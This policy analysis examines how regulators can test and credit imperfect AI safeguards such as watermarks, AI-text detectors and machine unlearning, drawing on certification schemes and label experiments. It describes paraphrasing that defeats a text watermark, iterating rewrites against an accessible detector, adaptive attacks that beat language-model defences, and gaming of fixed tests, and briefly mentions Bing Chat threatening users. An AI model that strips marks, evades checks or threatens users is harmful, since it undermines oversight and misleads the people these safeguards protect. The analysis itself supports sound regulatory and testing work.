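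A good product can fail this test. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would produce at least one false positive in 299 texts about 78% of the time. In a larger test of 2,995 texts, the developer can have up to 20 false positives and still show a rate below 1%, and the same detector would pass about 92% of the time. A developer with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test, which it wouldn't have if the regulator had the burden of proof.

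The calculation assumes independent trials. If all 299 texts came from one author, they would share that author's habits, and the test would provide little evidence about other authors' texts. Error rates also differ between kinds of text, so Nemecek and colleagues recommend reporting them separately. A company that claims a rate below 1% for each of ten kinds would need to test at least 299 texts of each kind.

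Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, independently tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on 1,992 human texts in six genres, matched with texts by four AI models. They chose human texts from before 2020 to ensure that no AI had written them. One commercial product, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text, so high accuracy is possible even though Workado's claim was unsupported. But the sample included only 100 restaurant reviews. Even if a detector wrongly flagged none of them, its false positive rate for restaurant reviews in general could still be about 3%.

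### What does an alarm mean?

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if marked texts are rare. The table assumes that a detector checks 10,000 texts. The detection rates, 80% before editing and 17% after, are OpenAI's.

| Marked texts | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
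| 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 1% | 170 | 90 | 35% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 11% |

The detector in the third row is just as good as the one in the first, but most of its alarms are wrong because only one text in a hundred carries a mark. An authority therefore can't set an acceptable false positive rate without an estimate of how common marked texts will be where people use the detector. A company's own test results can't provide that estimate, because the share of marked texts depends on which school or newsroom uses the detector.

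Jabarian and Imas suggest that the user of an AI-text detector should first decide how many false positives are tolerable. They then adjust every detector's threshold to meet that cap and compare how much AI text each still catches. Of the four detectors, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. This also stops each vendor from reporting results at the threshold that makes its product look best.

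An overly strict threshold can also make a working watermark appear to fail. Nemecek and colleagues followed their small watermark test with a larger one of 500 marked and 500 unmarked outputs per scheme. They set each threshold so that about 1% of unaltered, unmarked outputs would exceed it. Meta's AudioSeal had mostly failed against added noise at its published threshold. At the new, lower threshold, it detected 93.4% of noisy marked clips and flagged none of the noisy unmarked ones, which showed that the watermark had survived the noise. Changing the playback speed still defeated it.

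The detector for Google's SynthID-Text flagged 32.9% of watermarked texts after a program had summarised them, but it also flagged 27.5% of the summaries of unwatermarked texts. If 1,000 out of 10,000 summaries came from watermarked texts, the detector would correctly flag 329 summaries and wrongly flag 2,475. A regulator should therefore ask for the false positive rate after editing as well as before.

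### Tests against someone who adapts

These calculations treat errors as random, but people who want to defeat a technique look for its weak points. Suppose a filter blocks 2,995 randomly chosen harmful requests in a row. Probably fewer than 0.1% of such requests would get through. But if one unusual phrasing always gets through, an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online, and the 0.1% figure will no longer describe how often harmful requests get past the filter.

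In an adaptive test, the testers know how the technique works, watch how it responds, and change their approach after each failure. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences against images designed to fool classifiers, and defeated all of them with attacks tailored to each. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models in a similar way. Most of these had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

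The most useful facts to report from an adaptive test are how much effort the testers needed to defeat the technique for the first time, in queries, hours or money, and what they knew beforehand. If they never succeed, no formula can convert their failure into a confidence level, because better testers might have found a way in. If five specialists with full documentation fail for a month, that is good evidence that the technique would withstand a casual attacker and weaker evidence that it would withstand a government.

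Nemecek and colleagues would test basic certification against routine editing, and a higher level of certification against attackers with limited resources. They leave out attackers with unlimited resources.

Adaptive tests are expensive, so a regulator should save them for techniques that pass ordinary ones. In the larger test, detection of SynthID-Text fell from 86.6% to 6.4% after a freely available program paraphrased the text, so there is no need to hire specialists to find out whether that watermark would stop someone determined to remove it. The image watermarks that survived compression every time are better candidates for adaptive testing.

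### Why a fixed test invites gaming

Nemecek and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years, and that the cheating was discovered only when a third party tested the cars on the road. The cars' software recognised the laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015.

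Since 2017 the EU has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The rules set an emission limit and a range of permitted conditions, including temperature, altitude and the mix of town and motorway driving, but not an exact route. Manufacturers know what they have to achieve without knowing every detail of the test. At first the EU let cars emit about twice the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Realistic tests are often noisier, so a regulator that uses them may have to accept a looser limit.

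An AI company could cheat in the same way, for example by using a stronger watermark for accounts it knows belong to inspectors. But a fixed test can mislead even if nobody cheats. If engineers know which paraphrasing program a benchmark uses, they will adjust the watermark until it survives that program, but the watermark may do no better against other programs.

An inspector can reduce both problems by collecting outputs through an ordinary customer account and by keeping some of the edits secret until the test. The FTC's order against Workado allows the agency's representatives to pose as consumers. A fixed public test is still worth keeping because it lets people compare results across products and years. If a product does much better on the public part than on the secret part, the company has probably tuned it to the public part.

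### The laboratory model: FIPS 140-3

Cryptographic modules are hardware or software components that encrypt data. A vendor must have its module validated under the standard FIPS 140-3 before US federal agencies can use it for sensitive information. Nemecek and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for watermarks.

The vendor of a cryptographic module hires a private laboratory, which a national programme must have accredited, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). The laboratory tests the module and sends its documents and a signed recommendation to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian government. The CMVP's reviewers question the laboratory, which may have to go back to the vendor, before issuing a certificate. The vendor pays the laboratory, but the government's final say weakens the incentive to shop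 for a lenient one, because a careless report still has to get past the reviewers.

In 2026 NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a full submission, depending on the security level, up from $8,000 to $10,000 in 2020. The laboratory charges a separate fee. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

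Delays have been the programme's best-known weakness. In June 2022 the CMVP acknowledged a "significant backlog". It later issued interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five and followed a less rigorous review. atsec, a testing laboratory, reported in its *final call to submit for interim validation* that the queue had become much shorter. But Lawlor (2025), speaking for another laboratory, said the interim certificates had not significantly reduced waiting times. He estimated that about 15 people were handling a programme with 236 modules in process.

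The queue has since shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 23 November 2026 shows 183 modules. Of the twelve listed as waiting for review to begin, eight had joined since late October, and four storage devices from SK hynix had waited since 2025. Review can still take months. A module from the security company SafeLogic entered the queue on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and in late November it was still at the stage where reviewers and the laboratory resolve comments.

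During a six-month wait, an AI developer could replace the model, or someone could publish a new attack. Laboratories could reduce this problem by certifying a watermarking component separately, so that a developer could move it to a new model with a shorter check. The laboratories would still have to retest detection, because the new model may offer fewer word choices for embedding the watermark.

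A certificate also shows only that a product passed the standard's tests. In 2017 researchers found that an Infineon software library used in certified products generated weak encryption keys. Certification would be harder for AI because the standard itself doesn't exist. For uses such as elections and education, Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring a watermark detection rate of at least 90% after editing, with a false positive rate of no more than 1%. For critical uses they suggest 95% and 0.1%. In their larger test, the image and video watermarks met the 90% requirement, but SynthID-Text fell far short.

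### How often should an auditor inspect?

Unlearning needs a different kind of inspection, because an auditor can't prove from a model's parameters that a company removed someone's data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the auditing of unlearning as a game. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn and the auditor chooses how many tests to run, each without knowing the other's choice.

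The paper measures thoroughness by ε, from the standard for approximate unlearning. A small ε means thorough unlearning but a less accurate model. A company with a larger ε keeps more accuracy and is easier to catch. In the main version of the game, m tests catch it with probability

1 − e^(−mε).

Each test costs c, and a company that fails any test pays a fine p and has to unlearn properly. The auditor values both better compliance and the fines it collects minus the cost of testing. Since the company can't see how many tests the auditor plans, changing that number can't influence the company, so the auditor simply maximises its net income from fines. It runs

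m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

tests if ε is greater than c/p, and none otherwise. The following results are for a fine of 20 times the cost of a test. The number of tests is an average, so it need not be whole.

| Company's ε | Tests | Chance of catching the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% |

The number of tests rises and then falls because a few tests are enough to catch a company that has barely tried. As deletion requests increase, thorough unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the company chooses a larger ε and unlearns less thoroughly. The paper's main result is that the auditor can then run fewer tests and still catch the company more often, if the fine is high and there are already many requests. In the simulations with the high fine, testing fell once requests covered more than about 4.5%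 of the training data. With a low fine, the auditor always needs more tests as requests increase.

An authority shouldn't take this as permission to inspect less. The auditor does well in this scenario because the company complies less, and the people who asked for deletion are worse off. The result also depends on the auditor valuing income from fines. Many regulators can't keep the fines they impose, and a regulator that cares mainly about compliance would choose differently.

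Lin and colleagues also examine what happens if the auditor announces the number of tests in advance. Doing so lets the auditor influence the company's behavior and always improves the auditor's overall payoff. An auditor that values income highly enough announces fewer tests, and compliance gets worse, while one that cares more about compliance does better to announce more tests, and the company unlearns more thoroughly. Announcing the number of tests is compatible with the lesson from Volkswagen as long as the auditor keeps their content secret.

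Several of the paper's assumptions favor the auditor. The auditor has the most powerful test that the theory allows, the tests are independent, and in the main analysis they never fail a compliant company. Zero tolerance is risky without that last assumption. If each test had a false positive rate of 1%, seven independent tests would fail a compliant company about 7% of the time, and at a rate of 5% they would do so about 30% of the time. An auditor would therefore need to confirm a failed test before imposing a fine.

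*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the strongest tests of whether a model learned from a particular record can take more computation than retraining the model. It proposes a measure that takes less computation and needs only one comparison model.

There is little real-world evidence for the game. Lin and colleagues calibrated it on a 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits. They also note that China, which has steeper fines, has reduced its audits while some EU countries have increased theirs, but the Chinese rules cover the handling of personal information in general, so this is weak evidence about unlearning. The formula is more useful for showing that the right number of inspections depends on the fine and the cost of a test than for calculating that number.

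### Secrecy against verification

Making a watermark's detector public makes it easier for outsiders to check the watermark, but also easier for others to remove it. Suppose a detector catches 80% of rewritten versions of a text, and each rewrite is an independent attempt. Someone who can run the detector on ten rewrites has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that escapes. Without the detector, they would have to publish a version without knowing whether it would be caught.

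Regulators can resolve most of this conflict by separating the method from the key. A developer can publish how its watermark works while keeping the key used in its products secret. Researchers can then test the method with their own key, as Nemecek and colleagues did with SynthID-Text. Such tests can show how well the watermark survives editing, but not whether the developer's product uses the same settings.

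For the product itself, Nemecek and colleagues propose two levels of access. The public could query a detector a limited number of times, and accredited auditors would get more queries, also limited, on the company's premises. The auditors could measure error rates by submitting texts and recording the answers, without seeing the key. To show that its settings haven't changed since certification, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which would stop matching if they changed but wouldn't reveal them. A laboratory would have to look inside the system only to check how the company generates and stores its keys, and could do so under a confidentiality agreement, as it does for cryptographic modules.

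When an audit is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor. That seems acceptable for the key but not for the results, because an attacker learns little from a published detection rate, while a school deciding whether to use the detector needs it. Access to the detector also creates a privacy risk, because its records show who checked which text. Nemecek and colleagues would therefore limit how long companies keep these records and what they use them for.

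### Who can afford to be tested?

A test costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. A $200,000 audit would take 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 10% for one that earns $2 million. A volunteer project may have no revenue. Paperwork can also be a burden. Geomys, which maintains the open-source cryptographic module for the programming language Go, reported in 2026 that it had finished testing a new version but couldn't enter the validation list until it received a separate certificate.

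A nudification app with three employees can do great harm, so exempting small developers, though simplest, would be risky. Nemecek and colleagues would base the duty to prove that a watermark works on how people use the system. Every provider would submit its watermark to a publicly funded benchmark, at little cost. A company that used the system in a sensitive area such as elections would also pay for an accredited audit, even if someone else had developed the model. Volunteers who released an open model would have no duties beyond the benchmark.

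Companies can also share evidence. If fifty image apps use the same open-source watermark, one thorough test can establish how well it survives compression. Each company then has to show only that its app has the watermark switched on with the settings unchanged. This second check takes little effort, but it is still necessary because many apps have left such watermarks off.

Open developers have one advantage because anyone can test their work without asking permission. A regulator could accept published tests by university researchers in place of a paid audit, if the researchers used the current version and had no financial tie to the developer. But if anyone can download the model and remove the watermarking code, even excellent results apply only to unmodified copies.

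## Should a regulator accept an imperfect technique in the meantime?

A regulator can usually accept an imperfect technique for now if its failures do little harm and are discovered quickly, no sounder method is available, and nobody drops another protection because of it. Accepting a technique here means counting it as evidence that the company has met its duty. A company can still use a technique that the regulator doesn't accept.

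Some people would give a technique no credit until it is proven to work. Others would credit it as one safeguard among several, and a third group would credit a company's documented best efforts. A fourth group thinks the question is badly posed because it treats a political problem as a technical one.

### Refusing credit until there is proof

The case for refusing is mainly about incentives. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, which costs little. A robust watermark that outsiders can check costs much more, and users may leave for a competitor that doesn't mark its output. If a regulator also gives credit for the announcement, the company has even less reason to pay for anything better. Early acceptance can also make evidence harder to collect, as the FDA's approval of Makena did.

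The usual reply is that waiting for proof leaves people unprotected. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in this: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". It adds that AI companies control much of the evidence. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

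Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. When evidence is weak, regulators may have reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they have reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and the labelling of AI-generated content.

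This is a good answer to anyone who wants no duty until the science is settled, but a weaker one to a regulator who imposes the duty now and refuses credit for unproven ways of meeting it. Casper and colleagues discuss evidence that a risk exists. A regulator can act on modest evidence of a risk and still demand strong evidence that a company's safeguard reduces it.

When no technique can pass, refusing imperfect ones puts every company in breach. The regulator then has to punish them all for failing to do the impossible or, more probably, stop enforcing the rule. Britain's accreditation rule for message scanning has so far prevented false claims, but it has not protected anyone.

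### Does a weak label mislead people?

Another argument for refusing credit is that a weak technique can be worse than none, because people trust whatever it fails to catch. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested this by showing 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. A control group saw the headlines without warnings. For everyone else, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

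People rated the tagged false headlines as less accurate than the control group did (0.187 against 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they rated the untagged false headlines as slightly more accurate (0.229). The unwanted effect was about a third as large as the intended one. When asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said someone had checked and verified the headline.

A second experiment, with 1,568 people who sometimes share political content, used a much more obvious red stamp reading "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines. The table shows how many false headlines people would consider sharing.

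| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| Control group, no stamps | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, seen alongside stamped ones | 36.2% |

The stamps still reduced sharing of false headlines by about 9 percentage points on average (0.75 × 13.7 − 0.25 × 6.4). If both effects stayed the same size at any level of coverage, stamping would increase sharing overall only if it covered less than about a third of false headlines. OpenAI's detector, which recognised 17% of passages after a quarter of the words changed, would fall below that threshold. However, people would probably infer less from a missing stamp if stamps were rare, and most readers can't check text for a watermark.

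The effect also disappeared when the researchers stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, so that a missing stamp clearly meant "unchecked". Signed metadata from cameras might do the same for photographs, although these experiments didn't test that.

Tests of AI labels have found smaller side effects. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six. The labels caused people's belief that the pictured event had happened to fall by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled images and to rise by 0.057, about a fifth as much, for unlabelled ones. The rise was statistically significant for genuine photographs, where greater trust is justified, but not for unlabelled AI images.

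Two other studies differ on the size of the problem. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect, because seeing labels also made people more sceptical of everything. False assurance therefore seems real but modest in single-session surveys. People might come to rely on labels more after seeing them every day for years, which none of these experiments could measure.

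Correct labels on AI-generated images can still mislead people. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge claims in posts with either AI-generated or human-made images. People rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9%, against 82.1%). But the groups that saw labels were less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false.

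These people had taken "made with AI" to mean "false". For AI images, the pattern was stronger when all the labels were accurate than when some were wrong, so a better detector wouldn't fix it. That counts against crediting labels as protection from misinformation in general. There is better evidence for their narrower benefit. In two experiments with AI-generated images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

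### One layer among several

The second position is to require several techniques together, since each will sometimes fail and the others can catch what it misses. The European code on marking does this by requiring both metadata and a watermark where the format allows.

An imperfect technique can reduce safety if it replaces an existing safeguard instead of adding to it. Suppose moderators at an image-sharing site catch 60% of banned images, and the site adds a filter that catches 40%. If the two fail independently, the share of banned images that gets through falls from 40% to 24%. But if the site then dismisses the moderators because it has a filter, the share rises to 60%. The filter works equally well in both cases, so a regulator that gives credit for it should also check that the moderators are still there.

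Layering techniques also helps little when one action defeats them all. For example, someone can avoid both metadata and watermarks by generating an image with a model that adds neither.

### Documented best efforts

Crediting best efforts is appealing when nobody can do better, because a company that has tried the available techniques, tested them and recorded the results has behaved more responsibly than one that did nothing, even if the results are poor.

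Requiring records can also change behaviour. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. If every developer must keep such records, and courts can compare them across developers, being careful becomes an advantage.

The main objection comes from Lauren Edelman's research on how organisations respond to American employment law, which she set out in a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024) explains, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Many created visible structures such as new offices and grievance procedures. When one employer's structure survived a legal challenge, others copied it. Edelman thought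 this was most likely where a law is vague, regulates procedures and has weak enforcement.

Edelman and two co-authors extended the argument to the courts in 1999. They argued that judges could come to treat a grievance procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Through this symbolic compliance, companies would help define the standard by which the courts judged them.

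Later studies support the account. *When organizations rule* (2011) analysed 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. They deferred most when the person suing had little power, and when the case depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining them. Some of those employers may have treated people fairly, so the win rate alone doesn't show that the judgments were wrong.

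The problem extends beyond employment. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec observes that American law reduces companies' liability if they have "effective" internal compliance structures, in fields from environmental protection to health care, but finds little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct.

Machine unlearning fits Edelman's account well, because the person who asks for erasure usually has little power and nobody can tell from a model's parameters what has been erased. Watermarks are easier to police. Nemecek and colleagues point out that marking laws require something measurable, so an outsider can run a detector to show that a watermark is only symbolic.

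Edelman's work is also a warning about the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, because laws about procedures are among those that invite symbolic compliance. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by insisting that outsiders be able to scrutinise the records. A regulator that credits best efforts should therefore require the test results, including the bad ones, as well as a description of the testing programme.

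### Is detection the wrong thing to regulate?

Paul Friedl argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) that a better technique would not settle the matter, because Article 50(2) applies a single technical fix to problems as different as scams, disinformation and content moderation. Whether synthetic content is deceptive depends on the context, and deciding what to do about it is a political task for platforms, authorities and researchers as well as AI developers.

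Friedl also thinks the European code prepares badly for determined deceivers. They can strip out marks or use a system that never adds them. Forensic detection may then be the only remedy, but the code makes it optional. He objects, too, that the code makes detectors for images, video and audio public by default, because he expects deceivers to gain most in those media.

Friedl calls the two layers and continual testing in the code's technical measures "generally convincing". But he wants a permanent forum, led by a regulator, where everyone involved must cooperate and decisions about detection tools and who may use them are regularly revisited. The code offers only a taskforce that signatories are "encouraged" to join.

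The label experiments support Friedl's diagnosis, because people who learn that an image came from AI still have to work out whether the claim is true. The forum is a less complete answer, because its members would still have to decide whether a particular watermark works well enough, and the provider would still be best placed to add it. If the largest companies dominated the discussion, the forum could also produce the kind of industry-made standard that Edelman described. An authority that has to enforce Article 50(2) now can't replace it with a forum. Friedl's criticism is more useful to legislators, and to an authority deciding how much weight to give a watermark.

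### Four questions that decide a case

The choice between these positions depends on what happens if the regulator is wrong. If it accepts a technique that doesn't work, the damage depends on how serious each failure is and how long failures continue before anyone notices. If it refuses a technique that would have helped, the loss depends on what people could have used instead. In either case, the regulator has to count any protection that acceptance would push aside. It therefore needs to ask:

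1. How severe is the harm if the technique fails, and can anyone reverse it?
2. Would anyone notice the failure?
3. Is a sounder alternative available?
4. Would accepting the technique displace other protection?

A regulator can't simply turn the answers to these questions into a score, because some answers change how much others matter. For example, noticing a failure quickly helps much less if nobody can then stop the harm.

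The table applies them to three cases. In the first, a provider offers a text watermark as evidence that it has met the EU's marking duty. In the second, a company tells Clara that it has used approximate unlearning to erase her forum posts from its language model. In the third, a developer has used unlearning to remove hazardous virology knowledge from a capable model and wants to publish the model's parameters, or weights.

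| | Text watermark | Clara's request | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it fails | Usually small for any one passage | Disclosure of her illness, which nobody can undo | Possibly many deaths, and nobody can recall the weights |
| Would anyone notice? | Yes, if testers can use the detector | Probably not | Testers might before release, but misuse afterwards could stay hidden |
| Sounder alternative | None for marking pasted text | Retraining without her posts, at high cost | Keeping the weights private, or filtering the training data |
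| Protection displaced | Little, unless people treat the mark as proof | Retraining, if the company closes her request | Output filters, account checks and monitoring |

### A text watermark

The authority should give the provider credit for the watermark for now, but only for the detection rates the provider has shown. Refusing would leave pasted text with no mark at all and would gain little, since testers can measure the watermark's weaknesses and the provider can replace it.

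Regulators shouldn't extend the credit to other purposes. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which AI-written messages about public policy moved the views of 1,601 Americans by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the message made no significant difference, although 92% of those who saw an authorship label believed it. Even a perfect watermark might do little to reduce political persuasion, and a platform that offered one as its main defence against election manipulation should get no credit for it.

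The watermark is also poor evidence of cheating because it can't show who did the thinking, as Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research centre, points out. If a university punished students on the basis of a watermark, the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and the university could use a sounder method instead, such as questioning the student about the essay.

### One person's erasure request

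The company in Clara's case should get credit for reducing the risk, but not for erasing her posts. Unlearning may help while she waits by making the model less likely to repeat them. But she can't check whether it worked, and if the authority records her request as fulfilled, nobody has a reason to look again.

The authority could instead keep the request open until a model trained without her posts replaces the current one. Many developers will train a new version anyway, so the company would only have to exclude her posts and commit to a date. Without a date, a temporary measure could stay in place for as long as the company uses the current model.

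The answer depends on the facts. If Clara had posted only her office phone number, the authority might reasonably accept suppression. If the company had a small model trained on sharded data, exact unlearning would take little compute, and the authority would have no good reason to accept an approximate method.

### Hazardous knowledge in a public model

When a developer plans to release a model's weights, the regulator should not accept unlearning as evidence that the release is safe. Further training often restores unlearned knowledge, and anyone who downloads the weights can do that training in private. Counting unlearning as one of several layers of protection doesn't solve the problem, because a user who runs the model at home can remove the other layers too. Documenting best efforts doesn't solve it either, because the developer can't recall the weights after release.

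Filtering the training data deserves more credit because the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted further training well. But it doesn't stop an attacker who also supplies hazardous documents. The developer could also rely on evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous even with the knowledge restored.

If the developer kept the weights private and offered the model only through its own website, unlearning could reasonably count as one layer of protection. The developer could watch for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw the model if a test showed that the unlearned knowledge had returned.

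Refusing the technique does some harm here too, because researchers and small companies benefit from open models. But the warning about delay from Casper and colleagues is much less persuasive here than it is for the watermark, where demanding proof from the provider could delay a protection. Demanding proof from this developer delays the release of the product that creates the risk.

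## How can a rule stay valid as the evidence changes?

A rule about an immature technique stays valid longest if the law states the required result, officials can quickly amend the test and the figures, and someone has to review both by a set date. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content follows part of this design. Several of its provisions depend on how good the technology is, but the code rarely specifies who decides whether the technology has changed.

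### Techniques, results and processes

A rule can specify a technique, a result or a process. HIPAA specifies a technique by listing 18 identifiers for hospitals to delete. The limits on exhaust gases for 1975 cars specified a result. California's SB 53 mostly specifies a process, requiring developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

Rules that require a result usually last longest, because a company can change its technique without anyone amending the law. But an inspector has to be able to measure the result, and when it is hard to measure, each type of rule fails differently.

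| The rule | What an inspector checks | What goes wrong when the result is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Names a technique | Whether the company has installed it | Companies keep installing it after it has stopped working |
| Names a result | Whether the company has reached it | The regulator can't prove a breach, or accepts an indirect measure that misses the harm |
| Requires a process | Whether the company has followed it | Companies produce good paperwork whether or not anyone is safer |

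Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in a 2003 article that process rules suit cases where the regulator can't measure the result cheaply and companies differ too much for one technique to fit them all. Unlearning in large language models is such a case, so a law may have to prescribe a procedure, such as retraining without the data, and an audit of it. Process rules suit watermarks less well. Anyone with access to the detector can measure a detection rate, so a law on watermarks can specify a required result.

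The statute doesn't have to contain the figure. Nemecek and colleagues point out that laws commonly leave such details to implementing rules. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, names no standard for websites, but its implementing rules require websites to follow published accessibility guidelines. Officials can then update the standard without new legislation, though they may be slow to do so. The US Justice Department's 2024 rule for state and local government websites adopted version 2.1 of the guidelines about six months after version 2.2 came out. There isn't yet a figure for watermarks at any level, and Nemecek and colleagues observe that a rule can't refer to a benchmark that doesn't exist.

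### Letting the state of the art decide

A state-of-the-art clause seems to avoid the need to amend the rule, because the duty becomes stricter as techniques improve. How strict it becomes depends on the clause's wording.

German law distinguishes three levels of technical standard, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in 1978 in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The lowest, the generally accepted rules of technology, covers techniques that most practitioners regard as proven. The middle level, the state of the art, covers the most advanced techniques available, even if most practitioners have yet to accept them. Under the highest, the state of science and technology, the operator must take whatever precautions scientists consider necessary, and if nobody can yet build them, the authority may not license the plant.

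Article 50(2) of the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which sounds like a mixture of the lower two levels. A provider could argue that a better watermark doesn't count until most of the industry has accepted it. The Article is also far from the highest level, because a provider may release its system even if the best available watermark is poor. That is defensible for watermarks, whose failures usually do little harm, but it would be a bad model for a safeguard against biological weapons.

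Someone also has to decide what the state of the art is. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, an American appeals court ruled on two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The crews had missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radio receivers. Most tug owners at the time didn't supply them, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He could reach that conclusion because radios were cheap and plainly worked.

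An authority that wanted to say the same about watermarks would lack the evidence, because companies test with their own benchmarks and rarely publish comparisons. A company that discovers a better technique may also prefer to keep it secret. A technique can't become generally acknowledged until others know about it, and publishing it could make the company's own duty stricter.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 help only a little. The law firm Covington reports that the May 2026 draft defined "technically feasible" solutions as those companies can implement with currently available technology and methods. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that under the final version, cost alone doesn't exempt a provider, though it can count in assessing what is proportionate. It adds that the guidelines do not fully resolve the shortage of robust marks for text. Stephenson Harwood's *EU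 AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines are also non-binding, though the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

Two additions would stop a state-of-the-art clause from excusing poor performance. An authority could publish the main techniques' results on a common test each year, so that known figures define the state of the art. The rule could also set a minimum level of performance below which a technique earns no credit, even if no better one is available.

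### The European code's conditions

The code requires signatories to use both signed metadata and a watermark, but only "so long as no single marking technique can" meet the Article's four requirements under the state of the art. This applies to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Only the code requires both techniques. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines don't prescribe them, so a company that hasn't signed the code can argue that one is enough.

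A signatory will also be able to replace the two layers with other techniques, or with just one. It must prove to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Article, that the replacement performs at least as well as the Act and the code require. The proof should use recognised benchmarks. Until those exist, the signatory may rely on documented internal tests, which the authority can review.

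This puts the burden of proof on the right party, but the code sets no detection rate, so the new technique has to match a level of performance that nobody has specified. A company could make the test easy to pass by using long, unedited essays. An authority could solve this without changing the code by asking the company to run the old and new techniques on the same content, with the same edits.

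The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, but this permission is "limited in time until more reliable and robust detection mechanisms have emerged" and become the state of the art. The code sets no end date and doesn't specify who decides when better detectors have arrived. A company that prefers to restrict its detector has a reason to think they haven't.

According to the code, forensic detection, which doesn't rely on marks, is not yet mature. The code dates this judgement with the words "At the time of publication of the Code", which makes it easier to reopen. There is already some evidence for doing so. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, made almost no mistakes in an independent test. This isn't enough to show that forensic detection is mature, because the code covers four media and requires robustness as well as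 accuracy. But the code doesn't specify a test for maturity, and even a mature forensic detector would remain optional.

| Provision | What would end it | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of marking | A technique that meets all four requirements alone | None | The company offers proof and the authority reviews it |
| Restricted text detectors | Better detectors that have become the state of the art | None | Not specified |
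| Restricted access to forensic results | A better forensic mechanism | None | Not specified |
| Testing by internal benchmarks | Recognised benchmarks | None | In particular the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board and a taskforce |
| Watermark detectors that don't work together | An interoperability solution | 2 February 2027 | The code itself |

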